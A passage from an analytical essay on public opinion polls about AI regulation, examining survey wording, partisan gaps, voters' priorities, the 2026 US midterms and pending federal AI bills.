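ITIF's own suggestions are no more neutral. One would ask whether robots will raise people's standard of living "by reducing the price of goods and services", which takes the lower prices for granted. Another would ask about tax cuts paid for by the "massive tax revenues" of a larger economy. ITIF also says that 70% of Pew's respondents thought machines were likely to take over their own job, but the correct figure is 30% of workers. (The correct figure suits its argument better, because ITIF was pointing out that people fear robots mainly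 on other people's behalf.)

In 2026 ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* examined a Blue Rose Research report on AI and the cost of living. It called the report a Democratic messaging document because the report's stated aim was to find the language on AI that most increases support for Democrats. One question in the report asked people to choose between helping American workers, even if that limits technology companies' profits, and giving those companies incentives, even if they profit while eliminating jobs. Someone who thinks incentives would create jobs has no suitable answer. The question mostly measures whether people would rather companies or workers lose out.

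Blue Rose also tested an advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible basis. Such a test can help a campaign choose its message, but it doesn't measure what the public thought beforehand. According to ITIF, the same report found 44% of Americans optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic.

ITIF is itself an advocate in this debate. It argues that technology raises living standards by raising productivity, even though this eliminates some jobs, and it dismisses robot taxes and a universal basic income. It wants governments to do more to help displaced workers find new jobs, and in its article on Pew it guessed that more than 80% of people would support training for them. It accepts that public anxiety about AI is real.

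Neither set of criticisms applies to the questions from Quinnipiac, Annenberg and The Center Square, which describe no future and mention no profits. On these simpler questions people still want more regulation. "Too little" beat "too much" by about eight to one in Annenberg's survey and by more than three to one in The Center Square's, although it was not a majority in the latter. "Too little" therefore leads even when the wording is neutral, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

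### Costs and counter-arguments

Regulation is easy to support when a survey question mentions no drawback. The 2026 Eurobarometer mentioned constraints on developers, and 80% of Europeans still chose careful regulation. But hardly any respondents develop AI, and they might have answered differently if the drawback had been more expensive software for themselves.

Support for limiting automation may depend on whether the survey question includes a counter-argument. In Pew's 2017 survey, 85% of respondents favored restricting machines to dangerous or unhealthy work. Another question also gave the employer's side. On that question, 58% said there should be limits on the number of jobs that businesses can replace with machines, while 41% said that businesses are justified in automating if they get better work at lower cost. The two questions were about different policies, so the employer's argument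 may not explain the whole 27-point difference.

A better test would be a split-ballot experiment that told only half the sample about a law's drawbacks. None of the polls in the table did this. The choice of drawback would matter a great deal. Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life, and medical research was the only one where more people expected a good effect than a bad one (57% against 16%). A warning that regulation would delay new treatments would therefore be a much tougher test of support than a warning about company profits.

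The bell-curve method gives an idea of how much support such an argument could remove. Suppose it shifts everyone's view by 0.2 standard deviations, close to the average effect of the attitude-change programmes in the review that Gnambs and Appel cite. Counting only people with an opinion:

| Poll | "Too little" before the argument | "Too little" after it |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | 69% | 62% |
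| The Center Square | 56% | 48% |

A shift of about 0.5 standard deviations would be needed to end the majority in Annenberg's poll, more than most of those programmes achieved. A single moderately persuasive campaign could end the majority in The Center Square's poll. It's hard to say how firm the support is without knowing which poll is more accurate. Campaigns for regulation would also be trying to increase support.

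### The argument about China

Opponents of regulation often argue that it would let China overtake the United States. President Donald Trump has used this argument to oppose slowing AI down, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). In the AP-NORC poll the article describes, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half thought the same about competing with China. Respondents could call both important, so the poll doesn't show which they would choose if the two conflicted.

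Zhang and Dafoe tested arguments about China in 2018. They showed random groups a nationalist message, one about the dangers of an arms race, one about common humanity, or none. Everyone then judged whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race.

People who wanted more military AI were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, and only −0.12 even in the group that had read about the dangers of an arms race. If people had seen the two as alternatives, those who agreed with one would have tended to reject the other. An argument about China might therefore persuade people to support more spending on AI without making them give up safeguards.

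Part of this result may be due to acquiescence. Military cooperation is also a different subject from domestic regulation. When Annenberg asked more recently about AI's effect on American competition with China, 5% expected a positive effect, 43% expected a negative one and 30% weren't sure. Some respondents may have taken a positive effect on "competition" to mean an American victory, and others a friendlier relationship.

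### Doubts about the regulator

Many people who want AI regulated don't trust the government to do it. In 2018 Zhang and Dafoe asked how much confidence people had in various bodies to manage AI in the public interest. On a scale that apparently ran from 0 to 3, the federal government scored 1.05 and technology companies 1.33. The difference is well outside the margin of error.

Fox News's *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, and describes this view as largely consistent since 2023. RealClearPolling describes the same figures as growing doubt. Fox News's description is safer, because confidence fell by 3 points and, with samples of about 1,000 people, the margin of error on that change would be at least 4 points.

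Distrust of officials could raise or lower support for regulation. People who think officials are too close to the industry may want stricter laws, while people who think officials are incompetent may want none. When Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government and 15% the states, but 33% weren't sure. People are evidently surer that they want more regulation than they are about who should provide it.

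### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

AI was near the bottom of American voters' list of issues in the November 2026 election. At a Newsweek event, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said AI came last in his firm's post-election poll, with 1% of voters saying it drove their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In an AP-NORC survey, the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

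When the pollster asked the same voters which industries Democrats should crack down on, they placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

Asking people to rate each issue by itself hides this difference between opinion and salience. Zhang and Dafoe asked respondents to rate the importance of 13 problems with AI, from biased hiring to autonomous weapons. The average scores ranged only from 2.47 to 2.62, apparently out of 3. If people rate nearly every problem as important, their ratings can't show which one would change how they vote.

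The 1% could still be too low, because the list of issues separates AI from the cost of living. A voter who blames a data centre for a high electricity bill might tell the pollster that prices decided their vote. RealClearPolling describes a poll in which 29% chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job losses as AI improves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, think AI was probably connected to several issues that decided votes, including the economy and corruption.

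### Equal concern, unequal demand

In Pew's June 2025 survey, Republicans and Democrats were almost equally concerned about AI (50% and 51%), after moving in opposite directions. They are much further apart on what the government should do. In April 2025, 83% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans told Quinnipiac that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. Republicans were also more likely to have no opinion (24% against 10%), so the gap was narrower among people who took a side (91% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans). Annenberg found a similar gap in the summer of 2026, when 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans answered "too little" when asked about regulation, although Democrats were only 5 points more likely to expect AI to harm the country.

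Republicans may be more reluctant to regulate businesses, but Trump was also president in both years, so a question about what the government had done was partly a question about him. In AP-NORC's poll, 31% of adults approved of how he was dealing with AI. Pew's 2017 question about limits on replacing workers wasn't about the government's record, and the gap was only 6 points (60% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans were in favour). The parties differed far more on a guaranteed income, which taxpayers would have to fund (77% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans were in favour).

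Polls on the speed of AI have found party gaps of very different sizes. YouGov found in late May and early June 2026 that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. Chance does not easily explain the difference between a 5-point gap and a 22-point gap. Trump's opposition to a slowdown may have influenced Republicans between the two polls, but the polls also differed in their samples and wording.

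Support for regulation extends beyond people who fear AI. In a 2025 Quinnipiac poll, 60% of Americans in households earning over $200,000 a year said AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 26% of those in households earning under $50,000. Yet the two groups were almost equally likely to say the government was doing too little to regulate AI (65% and 69%). In Annenberg's survey, 63% of the heaviest users also said the government was doing too little.

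### The midterm elections of 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advice to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes AI as a newly prominent issue. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters linked to data centres. Hashim (2026), in the Transformer newsletter article *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

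Both descriptions can be right, since candidates often talk about issues that few people vote on. The poll figure suggests how small the direct effect may have been. If 1% of voters decided on the basis of AI, and 80% of those backed the candidate who was more critical of it, that candidate's margin would grow by

0.01 × (80 − 20) = 0.6 points

at most, because many of them would have voted the same way in any case. An effect of that size matters only in a very close race.

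The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, quotes an analysis that found Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and state governors' races. But Democrats did well almost everywhere, so finding out whether the advertisements helped would require comparing those races with similar ones that had no such advertisements.

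The defeat of AI's supporters in Congress is weak evidence too. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by then as AI "boosters", and concluded that boosters were the most likely to lose. Testing that conclusion requires knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters, which the article doesn't report. Even if the 15 were a random sample, 13 out of 15 would be compatible with a true share of boosters anywhere from about 60% to 98%. If 80% of all House Republicans were boosters, finding 13 among the 15 would be unsurprising.

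The best-known beneficiary of the industry's money, Senator Graham of South Carolina, lost to Annie Andrews, whose advertisements attacked him over data centres. Graham had received $4.5 million from AI donors, according to Newsweek. According to Hashim, this was the only competitive race that Leading the Future, an industry campaign group, joined, so its defeat is a single case in a very good year for Democrats.

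Local ballot measures are much better evidence that opinion affected votes, because people were voting on the issue itself. Mills reports that opponents of data centres won 40 of 41. In Annenberg's summer survey, opponents of new data centres also outnumbered supporters by more than four to one. But campaigners probably put measures on the ballot where they expected to win. A vote against a building that uses a town's water and electricity is also weak evidence of whether residents want safety tests for AI models.

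### The pending bills and the thermostat

Although few people based their vote on AI, the election may change the law. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced, though the president would have to sign the new bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes two other main proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

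If one of these bills becomes law, Wlezien's thermostatic model predicts that fewer people will say the government has done too little and more will say "about right" or "too much". The Quinnipiac and Annenberg polls could test this because, unlike polls taken around the time of the Privacy Act, they ask people to compare what the government does with what they want. Annenberg's poll could detect a fall of about 5 points from its present 68%.

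The fall should be larger after a strict law than after a weak one, and it should appear in both parties, mainly among people who have heard of the law. If only Democrats became more satisfied after a Democratic Congress passed the bill, they might be approving of their own party, whatever the law contained. Pew's measure of concern need not fall at all, and even the share answering "too little" could stay at 68% if more powerful models led people to want stricter rules.
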